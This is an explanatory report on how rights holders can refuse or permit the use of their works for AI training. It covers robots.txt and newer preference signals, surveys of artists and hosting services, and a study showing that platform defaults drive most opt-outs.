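# Consent to AI training: which rights holders can use the available mechanisms

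## What does it take to say yes or no to AI training?

Consent to AI training concerns whether people can agree to, refuse or set a price for the use of their writing, images, music or recordings to train AI models. Developers of generative models, the programs behind chatbots and image generators, need very large numbers of examples, many of which are copyrighted works. A rights holder, meaning whoever owns the copyright or a related right in a work, can respond with a machine-readable signal on a website, a reservation of rights under European Union law, a licensing deal, a lawsuit or a collective scheme. Each option requires something, such as a website of one's own or money for a lawyer, and rights holders differ greatly in what they have.

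### How a work reaches a training set

A work's route into AI training begins when someone publishes it, and copies soon follow. Some are authorised, as when a newspaper sells an article to another paper, and others are reposts or pirated files. A crawler, a program that automatically visits and copies web pages, then collects what it finds at each address, whether that is the original or a copy.

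Many developers download a collection that someone else has gathered instead of crawling the web themselves. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3 Generative AI Training Report*, released in May 2025 as a pre-publication version, describes both methods. Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages and a main source of text for language models, holds more than 250 billion pages from 17 years. Scraped datasets, including Common Crawl, made up 82% of the weighted training mix for GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. One collection can contain works from very different sources. The Pile, a public text dataset, combined Wikipedia, much of which carries an open licence, with Books3, a set of 196,640 books from an unauthorised file-sharing source. Developers often describe their data as "publicly available", but the Copyright Office cautions that this may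 mean only that the material is on the internet, whether or not anyone authorised the use.

Some data never passes through the open web. Developers use data that their own customers and users supply, and license material from publishers, intermediaries and specialised data suppliers.

Developers then filter the data. They remove error messages, mislabelled pictures and badly compressed images, and favour books, encyclopedias and academic papers. LAION, a non-profit that publishes image datasets, used software to estimate the chance that a picture carried a watermark, and marked everything above 80% as "unsafe" to keep spoiled images out of training. A photographer's watermark could therefore help to keep a picture out, though the filter wasn't designed to detect objections.

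Finally, the developer trains the model. For text, this means having the model predict each next fragment of a work, comparing the prediction with the real fragment and slightly adjusting the model's numerical parameters. By then a refusal comes too late for that model. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, add that later models may train on synthetic data from earlier ones, at which point nobody can trace the original rights holders. A refusal can also come too late at the crawling stage, because a signal added to a website in 2026 does not by itself remove the pages that a crawler archived in 2019.

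### Author, rights holder, site owner and platform

Up to four parties can have a say over a single copy of a work. The author made the work. The rights holder owns it, and may be an employer or publisher the author signed it over to. The site owner runs the website where the copy appears. The platform or hosting company runs the service the site runs on, and often decides which settings the site owner can change.

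A German lawsuit over one photograph shows that these roles can belong to different people. In *A Thousand Times No* (Rendle, Archer and colleagues, 2025), a panel discussion on opt-outs, the lawyer Adam Rendle recounts how LAION's dataset came to include a photographer's picture from a stock image library's website. The library held only a non-exclusive licence, but it was the library's terms of use that forbade automated copying. Music rights are divided further. Daan Archer, whose company built an opt-out system for the music societies of Ireland and Finland, told the panel that a complete opt-out for a song has to cover the collecting society, the music publisher and the recording.

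A refusal in one place also does not apply to copies elsewhere. A licensee may forget to opt out, and a pirate site will not try. A location-based signal covers only the content at one web address, so each copy at another address needs its own signal. A work-based signal in principle follows the work, but the metadata that carries it can be lost when a file moves between sites.

Four fictional rights holders serve as examples for comparing the mechanisms. The table lists who has which role for each.

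| Constructed example | Author | Rights holder | Site owner | Platform or host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National newspaper group | Staff, freelancers, photo agencies | Mostly the group | The group | Servers under the group's control |
| Illustrator with a hosted portfolio | The illustrator | The illustrator | The illustrator, within the host's settings | A portfolio hosting company |
| Novelist | The novelist | The publisher controls the rights by contract | The publisher and online bookshops | Retail platforms |
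| Community radio archive in a small language | Presenters, callers and musicians over forty years | Partly unknown | Volunteers | A web host and an audio-sharing service |

The newspaper group has lawyers, web engineers and millions of articles. The illustrator has several hundred pictures, which clients and fans repost. The novelist has ten books, all of which also circulate as pirate copies. The radio archive has 6,000 hours of recordings and very little paperwork.

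### Opt-in, opt-out and the legal default

An opt-in rule bars developers from using a work until the rights holder agrees, while an opt-out rule lets them use it until the rights holder objects. Rendle and colleagues' panel gave the examples of Spotify, which needs permission before it uses a song, and YouTube, which uses material unless rights holders tell it not to.

The choice between opt-in and opt-out matters most for people who do nothing, because their silence counts as a no under opt-in and a yes under opt-out. Hutiri and colleagues therefore describe opt-out as "opt-in by default". They argue that no rights holder can find every copy of a work or object to every AI system, and that individual creators have the hardest time keeping up as the technology changes. Some of the AI companies and others who responded to the Copyright Office's consultation said opt-out might be the only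 effective way to develop these systems. Ali Sternburg of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade body, argued on the panel that opt-outs bring compliance costs and make models worse for the public that uses them. The Office sided with copyright owners, on the principle that using someone's intellectual property requires consent.

Under an opt-in system, small rights holders who do not respond have their work kept out of the training set, but they are not paid. To be paid, they need a developer to ask for permission, and they must be able to answer. They give permission through a licence. An individual licence is a contract between one rights holder and one developer. A collective licence covers the works of many rights holders, usually through a collective management organisation, which licenses their works together, collects the fees and shares them out.

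In the United States, a developer who copies protected works without permission can claim fair use, an exception that courts decide case by case. If the claim succeeds, the developer didn't need consent, and the owner's objection has no effect under copyright law. Otherwise, the developer needed a licence. Results so far differ. *AI, Copyright, and the Commons* (Hollich, 2026) lists *Bartz v. Anthropic* as finding that training is fair use and *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* as finding that it is not. An appeals court upheld the *Ross* decision in September 2026 but said that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

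A 2019 EU directive allows text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of text or data, for any purpose and on any work that the user can lawfully access, unless the rights holder has reserved the right. The EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on whether this exception covers training generative models. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026), one of the Court's advisers, treats training as covered by the exception. But he advises the Court not to answer the training questions in the case before it, because nothing shows that Google trained its models on the claimant's articles.

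### The five parts of consent capacity

Consent capacity is what a rights holder needs for a yes or a no to take effect, starting with knowing that the choice exists. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) reports that 59% of 203 surveyed artists had never heard of robots.txt, the text file at the root of a website where its owner can ask named crawlers to stay out. Nearly all of these artists (113 of 119) gained a basic understanding from a short explanation, so this gap is easy to close. It is probably wider in the general population, because the researchers recruited through artists' professional networks and 83% of respondents had already taken some step in response to AI-generated art.

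Knowing about a signal such as robots.txt does little for rights holders who cannot edit it. Of 38 artists in the survey who had a personal website and knew about robots.txt, nine had no control over the file. The newspaper group can edit its own robots.txt in minutes, but the illustrator depends on what the hosting company offers, and the novelist has no access to the publisher's website, let alone a bookshop's.

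A rights holder may also have to prove that the work is theirs to license or withhold. This is fairly easy for the illustrator, at least for pictures that no client commissioned. The novelist has a contract, but it gives the decision to the publisher. In music, Archer told the panel, distributors often upload information about the recording but not the composition, so the records do not show everyone whose refusal counts. The radio archive has the most difficulty. Hutiri and colleagues observe that folk songs and struggle songs often have no traceable individual creator, and that the communities who cherish them may not regard them as individual property. In such cases, the archive cannot correctly fill in a form that asks for the owner's name.

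Negotiating or going to court also costs money. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that as of November 2026, the newspaper and its fellow plaintiffs, who assert 10.8 million works, were still waiting for a ruling on fair use. A plaintiff can pay for almost three years of litigation without learning whether the defendant needed permission. The newspaper group might be able to afford that, but the other three could not on their own. Negotiation costs less, but it requires the AI company to respond. When Archer's company telephoned 180 AI companies to tell them about its opt-out system, half did not pick up.

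Finally, a rights holder needs enough material to matter to a buyer. The company Rightsify told the Copyright Office that a rudimentary music model needs at least about 1,000 songs and a commercially viable one needs a million or more. The Office also cites a 2022 Google training set that included 4 million books. The novelist's ten books would be 0.00025% of that number. Developers may even be able to manage without the people who refuse. Researchers at Cornell trained an image model on about 70 million openly licensed pictures and reported performance comparable to that of Stable Diffusion 2, whose training set was more than thirty times as large.

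Buyers want more than volume, however. The U.S. Copyright Office mentions research by major developers in which data quality mattered more than quantity, and a video company that reportedly sought clips of "jaywalking". Thousands of hours of speech in a language with little else online could be attractive for similar reasons. But the archive could charge for that scarcity only if it could show that it had the rights to sell.

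A rights holder who lacks one part cannot always make up for it with another. Money can pay for technical help and legal advice, but it cannot replace a release form that a radio guest never signed in 1987. The mechanisms also have different requirements. A website signal requires knowledge and control, a lawsuit requires title and money, and a buyer's interest depends heavily on scale.

### Why rights holders do not refuse

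Low capacity explains only some of the low use of opt-outs, because the owners of large websites have the staff and skills to refuse, and most of them apparently do not. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* tracked 40,455 consistently popular sites up to October 2024. Among the very largest, 12–14% had a robots.txt file that fully disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 8–10% of the rest. These figures understate refusal somewhat, because about 14% of the 10,000 most popular sites blocked two of Anthropic's crawlers directly, nearly all of them without naming those crawlers in robots.txt.

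Some rights holders allow AI crawlers because they want visitors. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (*Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, 2026) think AI has broken the old bargain of the open web, in which creators and publishers supplied content and platforms sent back acknowledgement and traffic. But a shop that hopes a chatbot will mention its products still has a reason to let crawlers in. The crawler study found 79 popular sites that explicitly welcomed OpenAI's crawler, including shopping sites and right-wing misinformation sites that may have wanted to influence what models say. Other sites had been paid. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 sites removed their restrictions on the same crawler, and many of them belonged to publishers with licensing deals. Some people also share on principle. Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the best-known open licences, advises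 creators to choose the most permissive licence that meets their goals, because restrictive licences hinder people who want to reuse the work and do little to prevent AI use.

The evidence that people fail to opt out because they are unable to, rather than because they don't mind, is stronger for artists but still not conclusive. Squarespace, a website builder, offers a single button that disallows AI crawlers, and only 49 of the 293 artists in the study who used the service had switched it on. The researchers compare this 17% with the 75% of survey respondents who said they would be likely to adopt robots.txt, and attribute the difference to poor awareness and poor design. That explanation is plausible, but the two figures come from different groups of artists, the 75% covers only people who had just learned what robots.txt was, and people tend to overstate what they will do. Indifference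 could also explain part of the gap.

The constructed examples have the same ambiguity. The radio archive's volunteers might not block crawlers because they want speech software to work in their language, while the illustrator might not block them because the host's settings page never mentions AI. Counting robots.txt files cannot distinguish these reasons, so a researcher would have to ask the volunteers and the illustrator what they wanted.

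## Who can use robots.txt and similar signals?

To refuse a crawler with robots.txt, a person has to be able to edit the file and know which crawlers to name in it. Martijn Koster proposed the file in 1994, when most crawlers belonged to search engines. Hingle and Knodel (2025), in *Robots.txt Is Having a Moment*, argue that the file mainly serves people who control their own domains. Artists, musicians and writers who publish on other people's sites have no easy way to state a preference.

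### How a crawler reads the file

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published a formal version of Koster's idea in 2022. Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, define the file as a series of groups. Each group begins with one or more "User-agent" lines, which name crawlers, and continues with "Allow" and "Disallow" lines, which name parts of the site. Suppose the illustrator from the constructed examples wants to appear in ChatGPT's search results but stay out of OpenAI's training data. With full control of a website, the illustrator could write this:

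```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

A crawler should request this file first and follow the rules in the group that names it. The group for GPTBot, which collects OpenAI's training data, contains "Disallow: /". Every address on the site begins with a slash, so GPTBot should not fetch any of them. OAI-SearchBot, which serves OpenAI's search engine, may fetch everything, even the drafts folder, because the group with the asterisk applies only to crawlers without their own group.

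The illustrator's robots.txt file has no group for CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, so the rules under the asterisk apply and CCBot may copy the whole site except the drafts. OpenAI, or any other developer, could then find the same pages in Common Crawl's archive, so the file does not achieve what the illustrator wanted.

If several rules in a group match an address, the longest one applies, and "Allow" takes precedence in a tie. If there is no robots.txt file, a crawler may take everything. If the server fails to respond properly, the crawler must stay out, though after about 30 days it may treat the file as missing. Crawlers can store a copy of the file and should normally refresh it within 24 hours, so a new refusal may take a day to reach them.

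A robots.txt file is only a request. Koster and colleagues state that the rules "are not a form of access authorization" and warn that anyone can read the file, so the example also shows the public where the drafts are.

Mistakes in robots.txt files are fairly rare on large sites. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* found errors, such as a path without its opening slash, in about 1% of the sites it examined. But even specialists have misread the format. An earlier research team's program for interpreting the files had an estimated error rate of 10% until the *Somesite* researchers pointed out the problem.

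### Keeping up with crawler names

Knowing which names to list in robots.txt is harder than writing the rules. The crawler study sorts AI crawlers into three main types: those that collect training data, those that fetch a page when a chatbot user asks about it, and those that build search indexes. OpenAI has a separate crawler for each. Google and Apple each use one crawler for both search and training, so a site that blocks Googlebot to avoid training also risks disappearing from Google's search results. The site owner must instead write a rule for "Google-Extended", which is a label that Google checks before it uses pages for training, not a separate crawler.

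Company documentation isn't always a reliable guide to what each crawler is used for. According to Meta's documentation, the crawler Meta-ExternalFetcher fetches pages for its assistant. When the researchers prompted the assistant to visit their test sites, they saw two other crawler names, both of which Meta also used to collect training data.

The list of AI crawlers to block also keeps growing. OpenAI announced GPTBot in August 2023, and nobody could have named it in a file before then. The crawler study used a list of 24 names in 2024. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a survey of about 500 publishers by the news media standards body IPTC, tracks 63, though its list also includes general scraping tools. About 41% of the publishers block CCBot and 38% block GPTBot, but only 13% block DeepSeekBot and 6% block xAI's Grok. About half block no AI crawlers, and about a quarter block more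 than 20.

Of the publishers that block GPTBot, 14% do not block ClaudeBot, Anthropic's equivalent. Some such differences are probably deliberate, since a publisher may have a deal with one company and not another, but an outdated list would produce the same pattern. Subscription services offer to keep the list current for a small recurring fee, so publishers don't have to track new crawlers themselves. The newspaper group could easily afford the fee, but the radio archive's volunteers would first have to learn that such services exist.

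### Signals that state a purpose

A robots.txt rule controls who may visit a site but doesn't cover how they may use its pages afterwards, so several organisations have proposed signals that do.

Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, has added a "Content-Signal" line to robots.txt. A site can use it to answer yes or no to search, AI training and "ai-input", which means using a page to answer a chatbot user's question. DeviantArt, an online art community, introduced the tags "noai" and "noimageai" in 2022. A site places them in a page's code or in the header that its server sends with a file. The crawler study found "noai" on 17 of the 10,000 most popular websites in October 2024, and "noimageai" on 16.

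TDMRep, a protocol developed at the World Wide Web Consortium, lets a rights holder reserve text and data mining rights and link to terms of use. IPTC found TDMRep's site-wide file at nine publishers and ai.txt at three. The company Spawning designed its version of ai.txt to be read when a developer downloads a picture, so a refusal can apply to pictures already listed in a dataset. The Guardian's publisher has proposed a different file under the same name, and Hutiri and colleagues describe another from academic researchers. Two publishers used RSL, which adds a link in robots.txt to a file of licence terms.

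Other signals are embedded in the image file. The PLUS "DataMining" field records whether the rights holder permits data mining. C2PA, a standard for attaching a signed history to a media file, has an optional statement on AI training that can express permission or refusal. These work-based signals require much less of the person who sets them.

| Signal | Where it goes | Who can add it |
|---|---|---|
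| robots.txt, Content-Signal, RSL | Root of the site | Whoever controls that file |
| ai.txt, TDMRep's site-wide file | Root or a standard folder of the site | Whoever can upload files there |
| noai and noimageai | Page code or server header | Whoever can edit the page's code or the server's settings |
| PLUS field, C2PA statement | Inside the image file | Whoever exports the image |

The illustrator could add only the last kind of signal without the hosting company's help. A crawler would still have to download the picture and read the data inside it before the refusal could have any effect.

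IPTC recommends thirteen techniques to publishers, partly because different recipients look for different signals. A large publisher can add most of them in a single project, but for one person they are a long list of unfamiliar formats, some of which change. Microsoft has treated "NoArchive" and "NoCache", two older tags for search engines, as a refusal of AI use. According to *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026), it will stop doing so on 1 March 2027. Owners who rely on these tags and do not hear about the change will lose a refusal they had already made.

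### AI Preferences and the shared opt-out

The IETF set up a working group called AI Preferences in early 2025 to agree on a common vocabulary. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), the August 2026 draft, lets a site owner who wants search but not training write "train-ai=n, search=y". It defines training as using a work to change the learned parameters of a model that generates synthetic content. If two statements about the same work conflict, the refusal prevails. If there is no statement, the preference counts as "unknown" and the draft leaves others to decide what a developer may do, so people who don't know about the signal are no better off under it.

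The IETF's work on AI preferences is late, and its *AI Preferences (aipref)* shows the deadlines moving from August 2025 to August 2026. An earlier draft had failed the working group's final check for agreement, and the IETF's *Session Summary* (2025) describes the group as effectively "back to square one" that November. By March 2026, the group had removed many of the disputed terms. 日高 (2026) reports in *「検索はOK、学習はNG」をrobots.txtに書く草案* that a further draft has since brought the number of categories to three. Cooper (2026) writes in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that, as of early November, the group had nearly settled its definition of training and mostly agreed on search, but was still arguing about how to treat content that a model uses while answering a question.

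At the end of October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced support for a shared training opt-out, and all four have committed to deploying it by 2027, according to Cooper. Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* proposes an ordinary robots.txt group in which the "User-agent" line names a purpose instead of a crawler. Many crawlers can already read that format. The proposal has no formal standing at the IETF, where anyone may submit a draft, but Cooper thinks adoption by these four companies could make it the standard in practice.

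This would greatly reduce what a site owner has to know. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* acknowledges that operators previously had to maintain separate rules for every provider. The owner would still need to understand what the group covers, which will vary. Rijo reports that at Google it will also stop Gemini from using the pages to support its answers. There is no matching line for search, which Cooper finds notable because Google and Microsoft run almost the entire web search market.

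Under the 2022 standard, a crawler whose operator has not adopted the new label will ignore the shared group, as it would rules for any other crawler. Common Crawl was not among the four companies in the announcement. A site owner who replaces the old list with the shared group could therefore let in crawlers that the old list kept out. The shared opt-out still goes in robots.txt, so it does not help people who cannot edit that file.

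### What artists know and what their hosts allow

The best evidence on how many creators can edit robots.txt comes from a survey of visual artists. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* recruited artists through social circles, professional networks, Discord channels and social media groups, and asked them to pass the survey on. It kept answers from 203 artists, of whom two thirds considered themselves professionals and 87% earned money from art.

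As the previous section noted, 59% of the artists had never heard of robots.txt. The researchers also asked them to rate their familiarity with terms from 1 to 5, and included an invented term, "nearest diffusion tree", to catch careless answers. The average rating was 4.6 for "website" and 1.99 for robots.txt, only slightly above the 1.56 for the invented term.

Among survey respondents new to robots.txt, 75% said they would be likely to adopt it, although 77% were sceptical that AI companies would respect it. The survey's wording probably raised the first figure. The explanation respondents had just read described the file as "an easy way for artists to protect their work" and a "quick win", though it also warned that some companies ignore it.

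Among the artists who already knew about robots.txt, 38 had a personal website. Of these, 27 had not used robots.txt there, most often saying they did not know how. The other 11, about 5% of the whole sample, had used it. That number is too small to support a precise estimate for artists in general, but it shows that many who want to refuse AI training do not end up doing so.

The survey's sample was not random, and artists who dislike AI may have been more willing to answer and to forward the survey to friends who agree with them. More than half of the respondents lived in North America, and only two lived in Africa. All of them shared art online, and none was surveyed as a novelist, musician or broadcaster. The survey is therefore better evidence about what stops motivated artists than about how many creators object to training.

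In addition to artists' self-reports, the study examined 1,182 personal websites collected from the member directories of two American associations for concept artists and animation workers. The researchers used internet address records to identify each site's hosting company, then opened accounts with the eight most common services to see what a customer could change.

| What the artist can change in robots.txt | Hosting services, with their share of artist sites | Sites that disallow an AI crawler |
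|---|---|---|
| Any rule | Paid Wix (9.3%) | None |
| Only a button that refuses AI crawlers or search engines | Squarespace (20.7%) | 17% |
| Only an option that refuses search engines | Adobe Portfolio (4.8%), Weebly (3.1%) | None |
| Nothing | ArtStation (20.4%), free Wix (3.5%), Shopify (1.7%) | None |
| Nothing, but the company refuses AI crawlers for everyone | Carbonmade (1.5%) | All |

Only Squarespace and paid Wix, with 30% of the sites between them, let artists refuse AI crawlers through robots.txt. Only paid Wix, with 9.3%, let them write their own rules, and not one artist there had done so. The researchers tried it with their own account and found the interface confusing. (The shares in the table add up to 65%, while the study's text puts the eight services at over 78%. Either way, most of these artists relied on a company's settings.)

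Artists who use Squarespace's button don't need to know any crawler names, but they depend on Squarespace's list. When the researchers looked, the button blocked ten names, including CCBot and GPTBot but not ClaudeBot, Anthropic's main training crawler. It also blocked PerplexityBot, which serves a search engine, so an artist could not use the button to refuse training while remaining visible in AI search.

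These figures come from late 2024 and early 2025, and hosting companies can change their settings. The directories also list only artists who have a personal website and belong to an association. People who publish only on social media have even less control, so the hosting study probably overstates what creators in general can do.

### Copies at other addresses

Even with full control of a website, the illustrator could not set the rules for copies on other sites. If a fan reposts the illustrator's drawing on a forum, the forum's robots.txt applies, and if a client displays it on a company website, the company's robots.txt applies. Five of the 38 artists with their own sites told the researchers that they posted on several platforms and could change the rules on only one.

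A novelist with ten books cannot, in practice, protect them with a location-based signal such as robots.txt. The publisher and the bookshops could each add a rule to their websites, but crawlers could still copy all ten books from a single pirate site without one. The volunteers who run a radio archive can refuse crawlers on their own website, but they cannot edit the robots.txt file of the audio-sharing service that also hosts their recordings.

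A website's robots.txt may not cover the pictures the site displays. Many sites store their images on a separate delivery network so that pages load faster, and that network's address has its own robots.txt. An artist who blocks every AI crawler in a portfolio site's robots.txt may therefore have protected the captions but not the pictures.

Hingle and Knodel recommend putting signals inside the file because these can travel with a copy. IPTC likewise advises publishers to embed opt-outs in e-books and PDFs. Such signals work only if the rights holder adds them before the first upload, every later site preserves them, and developers look for them. Screenshots and pirated scans of printed novels have none of the original's metadata. For works already circulating before these metadata fields existed, new copies would have to replace the old ones.

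### Notices, watermarks and terms of service

People who cannot edit a server can object by writing a copyright notice, putting a watermark across the picture or publishing on a site whose terms forbid scraping. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) looked for these objections in CommonPool, a research dataset of 12.8 billion images and captions with more than two million downloads.

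CommonPool's builders started from Common Crawl's archived pages. They extracted the address of each image and the short description attached to it, and discarded the address of the page. They downloaded the images to remove duplicates and do some light filtering, but published only the image addresses and descriptions. Anyone who wants to train on CommonPool must download the images again from those addresses.

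In a sample of 47.7 million English-language entries, Lee and colleagues found copyright information in 1.22 million, or about 2.6%, which scales to roughly 122 million images in the full dataset. They conclude that a builder would have to check captions, visible text and metadata, because copyright information rarely appears in more than one of the three. Judging by their figures, however, checking only the copyright field in the image's metadata would find almost nine in ten of these cases.

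A copyright notice, however, identifies a picture's owner, and many photographers set their cameras to add one automatically, so it is not quite a refusal of AI training. Some of the 122 million owners may not mind their pictures being used, and many owners who object will have left no notice.

Watermarks were more common. The researchers inspected 955 random images by hand and found watermarks on 106, from which they estimated that 9–13% of the images in the dataset have one. Software often misses them. The detector with the best overall score on these images caught 59% of the watermarks, and about half of the images it flagged had none, because the detectors tended to flag any text as a watermark. LAION's published watermark scores did worse. At a threshold of 50%, they caught only about half of the watermarked images in a hand-checked sample, and two thirds of the images they flagged had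 no watermark. LAION's own cut-off of 80%, described in the previous section, is stricter and therefore catches fewer. A watermark is thus an unreliable way to keep a picture out of training, even when a developer filters for it.

The researchers read the terms of service of the 50 web domains that supplied the most images. About 60% of the images from these domains came from sites that prohibit scraping, though only 3.2% came from sites whose terms also mention AI. These terms reflect what the platforms want more than what their users want. Images on Pinterest, for instance, are covered by Pinterest's terms regardless of what their creators want.

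The robots.txt files of these domains also contained many refusals. Of the images on domains whose file named GPTBot, 93% were on domains that excluded it completely. But someone who downloads CommonPool with the default settings does not give a crawler name, so a rule against GPTBot does not apply to them. Around 314,000 images were at addresses that fully excluded CCBot, even though the dataset derives from Common Crawl, which respects robots.txt. Lee and colleagues suspect that the owners added the rule after Common Crawl's visit. The rule may instead have been there all along, since Common Crawl needed to fetch only the page, and the image may have been on another host whose robots.txt file it did not need to read.

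CommonPool's builders could have obtained much of this information but filtered on little of it. Later users will find it hard to filter more thoroughly from the published list, because 46% of the images from the top 50 domains have addresses that belong to a delivery network or a hosting service. Users can't learn the conditions on a photographer's own website from Amazon's terms for stored files, for example. Lee and colleagues recommend that builders publish the page address alongside the image address, so that users can at least find the site where someone may have refused permission.

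## Who decides when the creator does not control the website?

Companies that host websites often write robots.txt files for thousands of customers at once, and some use these files to refuse AI training even though no customer asked them to. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) calls this delegated consent because the company gives or refuses permission in its customers' place.

### Tracing a signal to whoever set it

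In October 2026, Lawenda crawled lists of Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domains, drawn mainly from Common Crawl's records, and 3,445,751 sites responded. A site counted as opting out if its robots.txt barred a named generative AI crawler from the whole site, or if it carried another signal against training, such as "ai-train=no", a "noai" tag or a TDMRep reservation. A rule that barred every crawler did not count, because it is not specific to AI.

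Lawenda then sorted the robots.txt files into four categories by comparing them with templates from hosting companies and shop platforms. A template is easy to recognise because all shops on one platform hide the same technical pages, such as the shopping cart, from crawlers.

| Category | How Lawenda identified it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor default | Template that opts out unless the owner changes a setting | Shoptet, IdoSell, PixelX |
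| Vendor option | Template whose opt-out the owner has to switch on | Cloudflare, Squarespace |
| Shared file | No known template, but identical on at least two sites that opt out | Plugins, copied lists |
| Individual file | Everything else | A file written for one site |

To check the program, a language model labelled 300 sites without access to the program's results. Its labels matched those results on whether there was an opt-out for 299 of the sites.

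Lawenda found opt-outs on only 45,837 sites, or 1.3%, ranging from 0.70% of the German sites to 3.82% of the Czech ones. Vendor defaults accounted for 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 71% of the Slovak ones, but only 15–20% in the other three countries, where individual files were the largest category. However, 43% of the individual files appeared to come from software, so fewer owners wrote their own refusal than the size of that category suggests.

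### The Shoptet update

Most of the Czech opt-outs came from Shoptet, a platform for online shops that serves the Czech and Slovak markets. About 60% of the Czech shops with Shoptet's template had the line "Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no" in their robots.txt. Their files were otherwise identical to those of the shops without that line.

Lawenda looked up older copies of 25 shops' files in Common Crawl's archive. In 23 of them, the line had appeared between mid-August and mid-September 2026. It is unlikely that so many shopkeepers made the same decision within a few weeks, so the change almost certainly came from Shoptet. The company's help pages describe three settings, for search, AI answers and AI training, and a shop can allow, disallow or leave unset each one. The defaults allow search, leave AI answers unset and disallow training, which produces exactly the line Lawenda found.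 The same values were preselected in a trial shop opened in November.

This template accounts for 78% of all opt-outs on the Czech list. Without it, the share of Czech sites that opt out would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%, close to the German rate.

About 1% of the shops had a line that permitted every use, so a few owners had evidently changed the setting. The remaining shops, almost 40%, had no such line. Their owners may have cleared it, or Shoptet's update may not have reached them. The file also doesn't show whether owners of shops with the standard line had read the setting and agreed with it, or had never opened the page.

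Lawenda also tested whether platforms explain the differences between countries. Before any adjustment, Czech sites were 3.24 percentage points more likely to opt out than German ones. Adjusting for each site's platform reduced the difference to 0.33 points. This adjustment probably overstates the effect of platforms, because it counted shops that had replaced their platform's file as having no platform. The timing of the Shoptet update is better evidence that the company caused the increase.

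The 78% figure applies only to sites that Common Crawl had recorded, which leaves out many that block its crawler. Lawenda measured this gap in Slovakia, where the registry publishes every registered domain, using a random sample of 10,000. Of the 7,787 sampled sites that responded, 4.30% opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Slovak list. Vendor defaults made up 30% of the sample's opt-outs, compared with 71% on the list. Lawenda could not repeat the check for Czech sites because the Czech registry does not publish its domains, but the true share of Czech opt-outs that come from vendor defaults is probably also well below 78%.

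### Settings that start on and settings that start off

Website owners rarely change the default setting. IdoSell, a Polish shop platform, blocks AI crawlers unless the merchant chooses to admit them, and 95.2% of its 2,558 Polish shops had the block. On the platforms where Lawenda could measure it, opt-outs that were on by default covered 60–95% of a vendor's sites. Opt-outs that owners had to switch on covered at most 2.1%, and 0.19% of Squarespace sites used its opt-out button.

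These figures are low partly because of the same gap in Common Crawl. Cloudflare's optional file blocks CCBot, so a site that switches it on tends to disappear from the lists that Lawenda used. In the Slovak sample, one of the 2,010 responding sites on the list used Cloudflare's file, compared with 46 of the 5,777 missing from it. Squarespace's button also blocks CCBot, so the study probably undercounts its users too. But even if the true figure were ten times the highest that Lawenda measured, it would be 21%, far below the 60% that the weakest default achieved.

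Motivation also matters, as people who have a reason to object appear much more likely to find the button. The earlier study of professional artists' websites found that 17% of those on Squarespace had switched it on, about ninety times the rate Lawenda found among Squarespace sites in general. The undercount accounts for only some of the difference, though the two studies also cover different years and countries.

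### Popular sites opt out more often

Lawenda also compared sites ranked by Tranco, a list of popular websites, with unranked ones. About 1% of the sites in each country were ranked, and these opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest. Of the 131 German sites in Tranco's top 10,000, 31.3% opted out.

The ratio was smallest in the Czech Republic and Slovakia. Shoptet's shops are rarely popular enough to be ranked, so its default mainly raised the opt-out rate among small sites. When Lawenda excluded all files that matched a vendor template, ranked sites in the five countries opted out 6.5 to 15.9 times as often as unranked sites.

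One explanation is that large sites have the staff to notice new crawlers and block them. But Lawenda cautions that the data do not measure owners' resources or preferences. Popular sites may have content that AI developers value more, or their owners may hear more of the public debate. Owners of small sites may want to appear in AI search. Lawenda also cites research finding that protective behaviour online depends more on attitudes, such as cynicism about privacy, than on digital skills.

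Vendors disagree about what small businesses want. Maho's *AI and crawlers*, the documentation for a shop software package, describes allowing search and AI answers but refusing training as the policy "most merchants want". Lee of Cloudflare suggests in *Say it once* that an online shop may want AI developers to train on everything, so that a chatbot recommends its sofas. If this is true of most shops, Shoptet's default withholds text that many of its customers would gladly let AI developers train on.

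### Three designs for the same setting

Lawenda compares three ways for a platform to handle the choice. It can set a default and tell owners about it, ask them when they sign up, or set nothing and wait for them to act.

The platform decides for every site owner who never changes the default. IdoSell refuses AI crawlers on its merchants' behalf by default, which protects people who have never heard of robots.txt but may also hide shops that wanted to be found. Lawenda's version of this design requires the platform to tell owners that it has opted out for them and how to reverse it. IdoSell documents its switch on a help page, which is weak notice for a merchant who has no reason to look there. A default can also permit training. Springnest's *Choosing how AI tools may use your content* says the website host ticks search, AI answers and training for every existing and new site, so customers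 who do nothing allow all three.

Cloudflare (2025) announced that it would ask the owner of every new domain at sign-up whether to allow AI crawlers, so the owner would have to decide. Its press release described this as blocking "by default", although owners could choose either answer. An owner's answer is better evidence of what they wanted than a setting they never changed, but Cloudflare did not ask people who had signed up earlier. They still had to find its one-click block, which more than a million customers had chosen since September 2024.

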